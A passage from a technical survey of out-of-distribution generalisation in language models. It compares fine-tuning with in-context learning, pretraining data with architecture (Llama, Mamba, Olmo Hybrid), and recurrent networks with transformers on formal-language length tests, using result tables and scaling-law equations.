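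The table gives OOD accuracy as the percentage of outputs that exactly match the correct expression. The figures for CFQ (a set of database queries), GeoQuery and SMCalFlow-CS are simple averages over each dataset's compositional splits, excluding a length split of SMCalFlow-CS. COGS consists of artificial sentences, with new grammatical structures in the test set.

| Method | Model | COGS | CFQ | GeoQuery | SMCalFlow-CS |
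|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | T5 60M | 88.7 | 27.8 | 70.4 | 37.4 |
| Fine-tuning | T5 11B | 89.8 | 36.7 | 69.8 | 34.8 |
| Fine-tuning | PaLM 8B | 90.6 | 34.0 | 73.0 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning | PaLM 62B | 93.6 | 53.4 | 73.9 | 37.6 |
| Prompt tuning | T5 60M | 66.1 | 0.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 |
| Prompt tuning | T5 3B | 90.5 | 26.4 | 68.9 | 0.0 |
| Prompt tuning | T5 11B | 89.5 | 38.1 | 78.3 | 11.2 |
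| In-context learning | PaLM 8B | 32.1 | 1.0 | 35.2 | 1.2 |
| In-context learning | PaLM 62B | 44.8 | 4.3 | 55.8 | 3.1 |
| In-context learning | PaLM 540B | 58.8 | 8.4 | 68.4 | 7.1 |

With fine-tuning, increasing T5's size about 180-fold made almost no difference on COGS and GeoQuery and slightly lowered accuracy on SMCalFlow-CS. Size did help on CFQ, especially for PaLM, which gained 19 points between 8 and 62 billion parameters. With the other two methods, larger models did better on every dataset, often by a wide margin.

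Model size has little effect on compositional generalisation when these models are fine-tuned, but a large effect when they are prompted. The steep improvement with prompting can start from a very low score, however. On GeoQuery, the prompted 540-billion-parameter PaLM was still 2 points behind a fine-tuned T5 9,000 times smaller, with 60 million parameters.

The results show little sign that architecture had an effect. After fine-tuning, PaLM 8B, a decoder, scored within about 3 points of T5 11B, an encoder-decoder, on all four datasets, and each model was ahead on two. The models also differed in pretraining, as in the question-answering study.

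These figures come from single runs, so gaps of a few points mean little. Qiu and colleagues also chose the fine-tuning settings on smaller models, T5-base and PaLM 8B, which may have disadvantaged the larger ones.

### Why fine-tuning gained so little from size

On the ID tests, the curves are probably flat because the small models had already reached the highest possible score; even the smallest fine-tuned T5 scored 100% on COGS. This does not explain the flat curves on the compositional splits. Qiu and colleagues examined a sample of questions that every model got wrong, and attributed only about 15% of the errors on GeoQuery's compositional splits and about 10% on SMCalFlow-CS to problems in the dataset, such as ambiguous labels.

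The errors suggest that large models can fit the training data too closely when fine-tuning changes all their weights. For the request "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team", the smallest T5 correctly looked up the members of the user's team. The largest followed the familiar pattern for calendar entries and created an event titled "Team Meeting".

The fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter T5 made a similar error on the river question, producing a query for rivers located in m0 instead of rivers that pass through it. In the training data, the expression for "river located in" occurs 51 times and the one for "river passing through" only 4 times. In 72% of its errors on that split, the model replaced a correct sequence of three symbols with one that was more common in training.

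Larger models did generally make fewer syntax errors, such as leaving a bracket open. The researchers did not find the same growing failure to combine familiar parts when they used prompt tuning or in-context learning. This is consistent with the idea that the failure comes from updating all the weights of a large model on a narrow dataset, and not from size alone. It also resembles Awadalla and colleagues' finding that GPT models lose effective robustness as they train on more SQuAD examples.

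### How much the prompt contained

The semantic-parsing comparison gives fine-tuning far more data than in-context learning. On SMCalFlow-CS, fine-tuning used about 21,000 training examples, while a prompt had room for about 23. On GeoQuery, the numbers were 440 and about 45. In-context learning came much closer to fine-tuning on GeoQuery, so some of its weakness elsewhere is probably due to a lack of examples.

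The choice of examples also had a large effect. A search program picked the training examples whose wording was most similar to the test sentence. For "Schedule a meeting with my manager", it could fill the prompt with examples about meetings and leave out the one that shows how to look up a manager. On the SMCalFlow-CS development data, only 58% of the prompts contained every symbol that the correct answer needed.

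To estimate what better examples could achieve, Qiu and colleagues used the correct output to help choose them. PaLM 540B's average accuracy on the cross-domain splits of SMCalFlow-CS rose from 7.1% to 38.7%, slightly above the fine-tuned PaLM 62B's 37.6%. This method cannot be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows that the model could combine the two skills much more often than it did with ordinarily chosen examples.

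A few months later, *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) improved on the weak CFQ result without using the answers. Its method prompted the model to break each question into parts, used those parts to select relevant examples, and built the expression step by step. This set a new record on CFQ with 1% of the training data that earlier methods used. The 8.4% in the table is therefore the result of one way of prompting, not a limit on in-context learning.

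Even with the simpler prompts, in-context learning outperformed fine-tuning on one kind of shift, in which GeoQuery's test expressions were longer than those in training. PaLM 540B scored 57.9% with in-context learning, while the best fine-tuned model scored 44.2%.

### The same information in the prompt or in the weights

Later researchers matched the data for fine-tuning and prompting more closely. Mosbach and colleagues had already given both methods 16 examples and shown that fine-tuning can equal or beat prompting on shifted inference data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that prompting did better with new facts. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked it about facts that follow from the documents but are not stated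 in them.

In one test, the training text described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the name always came before the description, and the model had to name them from their descriptions. In-context learning was almost perfect, but fine-tuning scored close to zero because the model always preferred names that had followed a description elsewhere in the training data. In-context learning also did much better on syllogisms with made-up words, such as inferring "All troff are yomp" from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon".

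The advantage of in-context learning was smaller when the facts formed a large, connected system of categories and properties. It almost vanished when the only fact the training text gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to. In-context learning still did better overall, even though the prompt held only an eighth of the documents for the largest datasets.

Model size affected this comparison too. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, in-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. An experimenter who had used only the smaller model might therefore have recommended fine-tuning.

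Better data can also remove much of fine-tuning's disadvantage. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training documents, and added these to the fine-tuning set. With the same architecture and number of parameters, fine-tuning then generalised about as well as in-context learning, and in many cases better.

### The April 2026 comparison

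Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that earlier studies disagree because they gave the two methods unequal resources or used data that models may already have seen in pretraining. Ghosh, Das and colleagues instead used artificial languages, each a set of strings, mostly of digits, that follow the rules of a grammar. They gave 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters the same example strings, either for fine-tuning or in the prompt.

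They then compared the probabilities that a model gave to valid strings and to invalid ones that differed by a single edit, to test how well it could tell them apart. The score is the chance that a random valid string ranks above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

On new strings from the same language, most models did better with fine-tuning than with in-context learning. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 regardless of size. In-context learning varied much more, and larger models were not always better at it. For instance, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model beat its 12-billion-parameter one. Replacing the digits with tokens that are rare in pretraining text also harmed in-context learning more than fine-tuning, even though the grammar stayed the same.

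For the OOD test, the researchers changed one to five of the grammar's rules. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

This is weaker evidence about ordinary distribution shifts than it may seem, because the shift changes the task as well as the inputs. The original grammar allows the sequence 1 2 3, but the first altered grammar has 1 3 2 instead, and nothing in the training strings indicates the change. A model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would have no reason to accept the new sequence, so it is unsurprising that both methods did badly once several rules had changed. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend in-context learning for OOD languages because it leaves the model's general abilities intact, but their OOD results show no clear advantage for it.

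They also ran the comparison on MNLI, where the task stays the same and only the genre of the text changes. There, fine-tuning did better on both ID and OOD data, in line with Mosbach and colleagues.

Ghosh and colleagues criticise the question-answering study by Awadalla and colleagues for fine-tuning its models for only two to five passes over the data. But too little training is unlikely to explain the lower robustness of those models, because the parameter-efficient versions, which Awadalla and colleagues trained for 10 to 15 passes, followed the same trends.

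Researchers can also combine the two methods by fine-tuning a model on prompts that contain worked examples. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares ways of choosing those examples for four open models on translation and two kinds of semantic parsing. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little when a later prompt contained closely related ones. Models trained with very similar examples did worse when no close match was available, and were more likely to copy an answer from the prompt. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples during training made the models robust in both situations.

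## Different architectures pretrained on the same text

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 pretrained different architectures on the same text, which avoids the main weakness of comparing released models. One found that the relation between a model's results on one dataset and its results on another depends mostly on the pretraining data and very little on architecture or size. Another found that Mamba and similar models generalise worse than transformers, but only after pretraining on a narrow range of text. The third found that models mixing attention with recurrent layers can learn from much less text, which is not the same as generalising better.

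### Loss-to-loss curves

These studies mainly measure loss, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A lower loss is better, and a model whose loss is 0.1 below another's gives the actual tokens about 10% more probability on average. Loss is a useful measure for small models because it falls smoothly even while their benchmark accuracy is no better than guessing.

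A loss-to-loss curve shows a model's loss on one dataset on the horizontal axis and its loss on another on the vertical axis, with one point per checkpoint. As training lowers both losses, the points move down and to the left. The curve plays the same role as the trend line in effective robustness. If a new architecture's points lie on the old architecture's curve, the new one generalises from the first dataset to the second as well as the old one. If they lie below it, the new architecture's loss on the second dataset is lower than its loss on the first would predict.

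Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, fitted these curves with a shifted power law:

$$L_y \approx E_y + K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa}$$

Here $L_x$ and $L_y$ are a model's losses on datasets $x$ and $y$. $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses on those datasets that a model pretrained on the same text could reach with unlimited size and data. The constants $K$ and $\kappa$ set the curve's steepness and bend. The researchers first estimated $E_x$ and $E_y$ from how loss fell with model size and training, then fitted $K$ and $\kappa$.

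Model size and amount of training enter this equation only through the losses. If $K = 1.5$, $\kappa = 1$, $E_x = 2$ and $E_y = 2.5$, a model with a loss of 3.0 on $x$ has a loss of 4.0 on $y$. A larger model with a loss of 2.8 on $x$ has a loss of 3.7 on $y$, which lies on the same curve. Different pretraining text could change the constants, so that a model with a loss of 3.0 on $x$ had a loss of 3.4 on $y$ instead of 4.0.

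### Changing one factor at a time

Mayilvahanan and colleagues pretrained two architectures from scratch: Llama, a decoder-only transformer, and Mamba. These models ranged from fewer than 70 million to about 420 million parameters. The pretraining datasets were C4 (general web pages), FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), and a version of The Pile without copyrighted material. The Pile is broader and includes scientific papers and code. The researchers added public models with up to 20 billion parameters, for a total of more than 6,000 checkpoints.

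They could not test every combination of pretraining data, tokenizer and architecture, so they then changed one of these at a time, kept the other two fixed, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. They measured loss on datasets that included general text and nine benchmarks. For the benchmarks, they measured the loss on the correct answer, given the question.

To compare the effects, Mayilvahanan and colleagues calculated the area between the original curve and the new one, measuring losses in bits per byte so that the tokenizer would not affect the scale. Changing the pretraining data gave an area of 0.22. Changing the architecture, model size, training sequence length or optimiser settings each gave 0.02, and changing the tokenizer gave 0.01. They describe the effect of architecture as limited and that of size as negligible, but these areas do not justify ranking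 one above the other.

The table compares the two architectures at about 420 million parameters, after about 8 billion tokens of training. The last column shows the average loss on five benchmarks.

| Pretraining text | Model | Loss on the same kind of text | Loss on The Pile | Average benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
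| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.13 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.05 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.68 |

Llama and Mamba learned each pretraining text equally well. Their average benchmark losses differ by at most 0.16, while switching the pretraining text from C4 to FineWeb-Edu lowers the average by 0.74 for Llama and 0.87 for Mamba.

A model trained on The Pile predicts The Pile better than a model trained on web pages does, almost by definition, because the text is in-distribution only for the first model. Comparing models on text that is new to both is more informative. The Mamba models trained on C4 and The Pile have almost the same loss on FineWeb-Edu (3.31 and 3.32) and similar average benchmark losses, but their losses differ on individual benchmarks. The model trained on C4 has a lower loss on PIQA's everyday physical reasoning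 (3.73 against 4.14), and the one trained on The Pile has a lower loss on MMLU's academic questions (4.51 against 5.04). Pretraining data can therefore change which tasks a model does well on without changing its average loss much.

Architecture has small effects of its own, and which architecture does better depends on the test. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba did better than Llama on the benchmarks but worse on The Pile.

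One group of public models also fell well off the curve of otherwise comparable models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this may be because these models, unlike their own, use the same weights for the table that represents input tokens and the layer that predicts the next token, but they did not test this. Sharing weights is an architectural choice, so if they are right, architecture can matter more than the comparison of Llama and Mamba suggests.

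The researchers argue that other architectures are unlikely to behave differently, because Llama, GPT and Mamba represent the dominant designs. Their evidence is too limited to establish this. Only their own, fairly small models were trained under matched conditions, and most of the larger public models had been trained on The Pile, the broadest of the datasets.

### Moving along a curve or onto another one

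A larger model or a more efficient architecture can reach a lower loss on the pretraining text, and with it a lower loss on other text. In these experiments, the data largely determined the curve relating the two losses, and size and architecture determined how far along that curve a model got.

This result agrees with the single trend that Awadalla and colleagues found in question answering. Because the architectures here were pretrained on the same text, it also removes one of the main doubts about their finding.

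Mayilvahanan and colleagues recommend choosing data to suit the intended use and an architecture that trains efficiently. This advice depends on architectures still sharing a curve when the test material is very different from the pretraining text.

### Pretraining on web pages only

*How Does Sequence Modeling Architecture Influence Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) challenges that assumption, arguing that the usual pretraining mixtures hide differences between architectures. Developers combine as many kinds of text as they can, so most test text resembles something in the training data, and a test of general language ability becomes an in-distribution test.

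Their experiments used SlimPajama, a dataset with seven parts. Two contain general web pages, and the other five contain books, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, GitHub code, and Stack Exchange questions and answers. In the broad setting, the researchers pretrained models on all seven parts and tested them on held-out text from the same mixture. In the narrow setting, they pretrained only on the web pages and tested on the papers, code, and Stack Exchange posts. SlimPajama has no duplicates across its parts, so the test documents should not have appeared in the training text.

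One study compared eleven architectures at about 110 million parameters and four at about 1.3 billion. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens and used the same vocabulary. Some of the architectures were transformers with full attention, and one was a transformer whose attention reached back only 256 tokens. Most of the rest, such as Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet, carry a fixed-size state from token to token.

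In the broad setting, models with the same pretraining loss had similar test losses whatever their architecture, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues would predict. In the narrow setting, among models with the same pretraining loss, the transformers with full attention had the lowest losses on the unfamiliar text, and the models with a fixed-size state did significantly worse. The pattern held at both sizes.

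The models scored similarly across thirteen standard benchmark tasks, with averages of 50.4 for the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, 49.8 for Mamba-1 and 50.7 for Mamba-2. They differed far more on tasks that require finding information in a given document. On one of these, SWDE, the transformer scored 75.1%, Mamba-1 36.1% and Mamba-2 38.0%.

### Selecting any earlier token

To find the cause, Lu and colleagues changed individual components of the 110-million-parameter models and repeated the narrow test. Mamba uses the current token to set how fast old information fades. Removing this mechanism slowed training but did not raise the OOD loss at a given pretraining loss. Then removing Mamba's convolution, which combines neighbouring tokens, did not raise it either. Both components speed up training but do not improve OOD generalisation at a given pretraining loss.

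Three changes to the transformer did put it on a worse curve. The first limited how far back attention could reach, and shorter limits gave worse results. The second changed how attention chooses tokens. Normally, a layer compares each token's query, a set of numbers, with a key from every earlier token and gives more weight to better matches. The researchers replaced the keys, or both the keys and the queries, with learned constants that did not depend on the text. The third change spread attention more evenly over the earlier tokens, so that no single one stood out.

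One study concludes that a layer must be able to select any earlier token by its content, an ability called "full-sequence arbitrary selection". A model with a fixed-size state cannot do this directly, because it has already compressed the earlier text.

The researchers tested the principle with a deliberately simple architecture. Ordinary attention takes a weighted average over many tokens, whereas this design takes information only from the highest-scoring token. It came close to the full transformer on unfamiliar text at both 110 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Because it was slow to train, they also built a more practical version that selects a block of 128 tokens and combines it with the most recent ones. This version also came close to the transformer and did better than both versions of Mamba.

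This is good evidence that a model does not need to average over many tokens if it can select one, but weaker evidence about why Mamba falls behind. The new designs keep the rest of the transformer, including the comparison of queries and keys, so they differ from Mamba in more than the ability to select. Adding selection to Mamba and changing nothing else would be a stronger test.

### Does broad text hide the difference or remove it?

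The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained models on web pages alone, but tested them mostly on other web text and on short questions. On The Pile, which is less like web pages, their results match the pattern Lu and colleagues describe. Mamba's loss is 0.13 higher than Llama's after training on FineWeb-Edu and 0.08 higher after training on C4, although both had learned the web text equally well. A gap of 0.13 means that Mamba gives the actual tokens about 12% less probability than Llama does. In a slightly smaller pair of models, the gaps are 0.17 and 0.10. The gap disappears when the models train on The Pile itself.

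Architecture therefore seems to affect generalisation when the test text is far from the pretraining text. Pretraining data has a much larger effect, since training Mamba on The Pile instead of FineWeb-Edu lowers its loss on that text by 1.27.

Lu and colleagues write that architecture weakens these abilities "independent of data or other factors". Their results do not support this wording, because the same architectures show no clear gap after broad pretraining. The weakness may persist and reappear on any material outside the mixture. Or examples of code and scientific writing may teach Mamba what it failed to infer from web pages, in which case no weakness would remain. Researchers could find out by pretraining on a broad mixture with one kind of text left out, then testing on that kind.

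The choice of test text could also explain part of the gap. Code and scientific papers repeat unusual names and symbols, so predicting them often means copying an exact string from much earlier, which is hard for a model with a fixed-size state. The Pile also contains such text, but Mamba matches Llama there after training on it. This suggests that unfamiliarity matters too, although an average over The Pile could hide a gap on its code.

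A smaller concern is that Lu and colleagues used one learning rate for all architectures of a given size, which may have suited some better than others. Comparing models at equal pretraining loss reduces the problem but may not remove it.

### Olmo Hybrid and its transformer counterpart

A model can also combine attention and recurrence. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this combination at a much larger scale. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Olmo 3 7B, an earlier transformer from the same institute.

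In Olmo 3, three of every four layers use attention that reaches back only 4,096 tokens, and the fourth uses full attention. Olmo Hybrid replaces the three limited layers with recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet. Each part, or head, of such a layer has a memory $S_t$, a matrix that it updates with every token $t$:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

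The vector $v_t$ is the information to store, $k_t$ acts as the address where it is stored, and $q_t$ is the address from which the head reads its output $y_t$. The identity matrix $I$ leaves the memory unchanged. The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, makes the whole memory fade. The term with $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, changes what was already stored at address $k_t$. The old content is erased at $\beta_t = 0.5$, and its sign is reversed at higher values. The memory stays the same size however long the text is.

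Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 are closely but not perfectly matched. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. The counts are close because the researchers reduced the number and size of the heads to offset the extra weights in Gated DeltaNet. The models trained at about the same speed, and pretraining used the same configuration apart from a few small changes. They differ more in the next stage, mid-training, which uses a smaller set of selected text, because Olmo Hybrid used a slightly different data mixture and twice the batch size. Comparisons made directly after pretraining therefore have the fewest differences other than architecture.

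Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. Since the two models need about the same computation per token, it also used about 35% less computation.

### The fitted scaling laws

To measure the saving under tighter control, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. All of them used the same data and optimiser settings. The researchers recorded each model's loss at five points in training and fitted a scaling law to the 35 results for each architecture:

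$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed exponents, unrelated to the quantities with the same names in Gated DeltaNet.

When the researchers fitted all five constants freely, the estimates were too uncertain to compare individually, so they set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and refitted the other three. The hybrid's $B$ was 83.7 and the transformer's was 94.9, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. Neither $A$ (70.1 and 71.8) nor $E$ differed clearly between the two. The hybrid's clearest advantage is that it needs less data.

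A modest difference in $B$ implies a large saving because the exponent is small. If $A$ and $E$ were equal, the transformer would need more tokens than a hybrid of the same size by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

Using the free fit, Merrill and colleagues project that the saving rises from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.7 at 7 billion and 1.9 at 70 billion. The 35% saving in the full-size run corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. The projection for 70 billion parameters is much less certain because no model in the fit had more than about 1 billion. For a fixed budget of $10^{22}$ operations, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 lower, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

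The full-size models also allow a rough comparison of architecture with size. The average loss over eleven kinds of text was 2.17 for Olmo 3 7B, 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid 7B and 2.02 for Olmo 3 32B. Changing the architecture lowered the loss by 0.03, and using more than four times as many parameters lowered it by 0.15. The larger model trained on about as many tokens as the smaller ones, so its training also took more than four times the computation.

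The type of recurrent layer also matters. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet had a lower loss than the transformer on mathematics, programming and question-answering tasks (0.669 against 0.682 bits per byte), but a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers (0.698) and pure Mamba-2 (0.718) had higher losses. A finding about one recurrent architecture may therefore not apply to another. These models had the same layout but somewhat different parameter counts, so the smaller differences in loss are uncertain.

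Merrill and colleagues suggest that the hybrid learns faster because it can compute things that a transformer cannot. The evidence is mixed. Their theory relies on the recurrent layers' ability to reverse the sign of stored content, but hybrids without that ability had almost the same losses on ordinary tasks.

### Results on longer inputs

After mid-training, both models received further training on long documents. Merrill and colleagues then tested them on RULER, a set of tasks that require finding and combining information in a long text. At 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 and Olmo Hybrid 85.0, but Olmo Hybrid used a different method of adapting to long text. When both models used Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the change of architecture accounts for at most 6 of the 14 points. Also with Olmo 3's method, at 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3, the transformer, scored 95.8 and the hybrid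 92.8.

The RULER test does not show how the models handle inputs longer than those in training, because its texts fit within the length the developers had prepared the models for. The study's evidence about longer inputs comes from separate models with only four layers, trained on artificial programs. In one task, a program repeatedly swaps the values of its variables, and the model must give the final value of one variable. Training programs had up to 64 swaps and test programs up to 128. The hybrid and the pure recurrent model stayed close to perfect, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps rose.

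In a harder task, the model had to use the final value to look up an item in a list of zeros and ones, and the list grew with the number of swaps. Only the hybrid remained almost perfect at 128 swaps. Without the ability to reverse signs, its accuracy fell to 57%, close to guessing, so this ability matters on this task even though it made little difference on ordinary text.

For each architecture, the researchers reported the run that did best on the longest inputs, so a typical run may generalise less well than the reported one.

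### Learning faster and generalising better

The saving in tokens shows that Olmo Hybrid learns faster than Olmo 3. Comparing the two models at equal loss would show whether Olmo Hybrid also generalises better out of distribution.

Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to match the final web-text loss of Olmo 3, a transformer, but 49% fewer to match its accuracy on MMLU. It therefore reached Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy while its web-text loss was still higher, which suggests that accuracy does not depend only on loss.

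At the end of pretraining, however, Olmo Hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on programming tasks (17.1 against 19.6) and on a group of tasks that consists mostly of question answering (66.8 against 68.5), despite having the lower loss. A transformer with the same loss would be expected to do better on these tasks. Olmo Hybrid overtook Olmo 3 on both after mid-training, but the two models were mid-trained differently, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from architecture. Each full-size model was also pretrained only once, so the gaps may be partly due to chance.

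The advantage did not carry over evenly to later training either. Merrill and colleagues applied part of Olmo 3's recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The hybrid then scored higher on MMLU (73.6 against 69.1) but lower on the 2025 problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition (10.2 against 20.4). They suspect that the training data, chosen for Olmo 3, suited the hybrid less well, and they found that its results were unusually sensitive to the software settings used to run it.

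These benchmarks are also a poor test of generalisation to unfamiliar text, since Olmo's pretraining data cover many kinds of writing. Lu and colleagues' narrow test would be more informative. Their principle implies that a hybrid should do about as well as a transformer on it, because the hybrid's full-attention layers can select any earlier token. However, they did not test such a hybrid, and the scaling laws for Olmo Hybrid come from models trained on a broad mixture of data.

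Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes a large part of recent gains in AI capability to better algorithms, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026). This category is broader than architecture because it also includes more efficient training methods.

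## Formal languages: test inputs longer than the training inputs

With natural text, researchers can rarely be sure that a test is out-of-distribution, because the pretraining data may contain something similar. Formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, avoid this problem. If every training string has at most 40 symbols, a string of 100 symbols is certainly new, and the rule still gives one correct answer. On such tests, architecture often determines whether a model scores perfectly or at chance, while making a transformer larger has improved accuracy little. However, the tasks are narrow and most of the models are tiny.

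### Parity and the two-state machine

In the parity task, a model receives a string of zeros and ones and has to decide whether the number of ones is even or odd. A machine with just two states, "even" and "odd", can solve it. The machine starts in "even" and takes in one bit at a time. It switches state at every 1 and stays where it is at every 0. For the string 01101, it goes through these states:

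| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | even | odd | even | even | odd |

The last state is the answer. With 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd", each step is

$$s_t = (s_{t-1} + x_t) \bmod 2$$

where $x_t$ is the current bit and $s_0 = 0$. The update is the same at every step, so a machine that handles the fifth bit correctly also handles the five-hundredth. A recurrent network has this form, because it applies one set of weights to its state and the next symbol over and over. If training on short strings produces the right update, the network can process long strings too.

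A rule that depends on fixed positions may not carry over to longer inputs. Suppose a network has a separate weight for each position and trains on strings of up to 40 bits. Training never corrects the weight for position 41, so it could have any value. One wrong weight is enough to make the network fail at parity, because a model that ignores a single random bit is right only half the time.

Transformers use the same weights at every position, but they can have a similar problem. Most use position encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's place in the text. The encodings for positions beyond 40 would not have occurred in training.

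### Tasks grouped by the memory they need

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks of this kind. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings had 41 to 500.

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies formal languages by the simplest machine that can handle them. Parity needs only a fixed number of states. Reversing a string needs a stack, a memory where the machine can access only the newest item. The machine puts the symbols on the stack one by one, then takes them off in reverse order. Writing a string out twice needs a tape, a memory where the machine can access every entry.

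The researchers compared transformers, plain recurrent networks, plain recurrent networks with an added stack or tape, and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep in memory. The table shows each architecture's best accuracy (%) on the longer strings across ten random seeds and several settings. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the first three tasks and 20% on sorting.

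| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reversing a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Writing a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Sorting five kinds of symbol | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

The recurrent networks mostly match the hierarchy. Each added form of memory lets the network solve more tasks, but even the network with a tape scored only 58.5% on binary multiplication. Transformers do not fit the hierarchy at all. They fail on parity, one of the easiest tasks, but succeed at sorting, where the order of the input does not affect the result.

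There is good evidence that the successful networks had learned the intended rule. On parity, the recurrent network's internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the latest bit and the parity so far. On reversal, the stack-augmented network added each symbol to its stack until the input ended, then removed the symbols one by one.

The researchers also found why a transformer did only partly well on a task about moving around a ring of five positions. It had learned to count each kind of move by averaging over the whole string, which gives the share of each move rather than the number. One extra move changes the share by 0.025 in a string of 40 moves but by only 0.002 in a string of 500, so the right answer becomes harder to distinguish from the wrong ones as strings get longer.

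The best of ten seeds shows whether an architecture can learn a rule, but not how often it does. The network with a tape reached 100% on binary addition in its best run but averaged 74.3%. The transformer averaged 35.7% on sorting.

The transformer's results also depend on how it produces its output. In the main experiment, it produced all the output symbols at once. When it instead generated them one at a time, with access to the earlier ones, its best score for writing a string twice rose from 52.8% to 100%, but its best score for sorting fell from 91.9% to 40.4%.

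### More data and more layers

Delétang and colleagues tested whether scale would help by training transformers with 5 to 25 layers for 100,000 to 10 million steps. Every step used fresh examples, so more steps also meant more data. Accuracy on parity stayed between 49.9% and 52.0%, and accuracy on the other tasks generally did not improve either. The researchers concluded that, in their setting, the Chomsky hierarchy puts a hard limit on what scaling can achieve.

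The evidence about training data is stronger than the evidence about size. The amount of data varied a hundredfold, but the number of layers varied only fivefold, and the layers were 64 values wide. The largest network had only about 1.2 million weights, by the usual formula for a transformer layer. The deepest networks may not have trained properly, since they scored 50.1% at every amount of training on a task that the five-layer network almost solved.

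Transformers also need more data to learn such tasks. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that they learn to track a changing state fairly efficiently when all strings have the same length, but need far more training data to do so at several lengths, even when the test strings are no longer than the training strings.

### Following one rule when a prompt breaks another

Prompts that break a rule obeyed by every training string also make a formal-language test certainly OOD, whatever their length. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) uses such prompts. In one of its six languages, each string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the rule about order, but a model can still satisfy the rule about numbers by adding one more "a".

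The table shows the percentage of completed strings that followed the rule the prompt had left intact, averaged over five seeds. The xLSTM is a recent extension of the LSTM. The researchers also tested a purely linear model, which could not learn the languages.

| Language | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first "b", an even number of a's | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
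| b's, then an even number of a's | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| a's, then equally many b's | 15 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
| Nested brackets and parentheses | 13 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
| Equally many a's, b's and c's, in order | 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Paired brackets and parentheses, in any nesting | 13 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

No architecture is best on every language. The LSTM leads or ties on the first two, where the model must track whether the number of a's is even, as in parity. The transformer leads on the next three, and they are about equal on the last. Making the transformer larger did not meaningfully improve its results on the first two languages.

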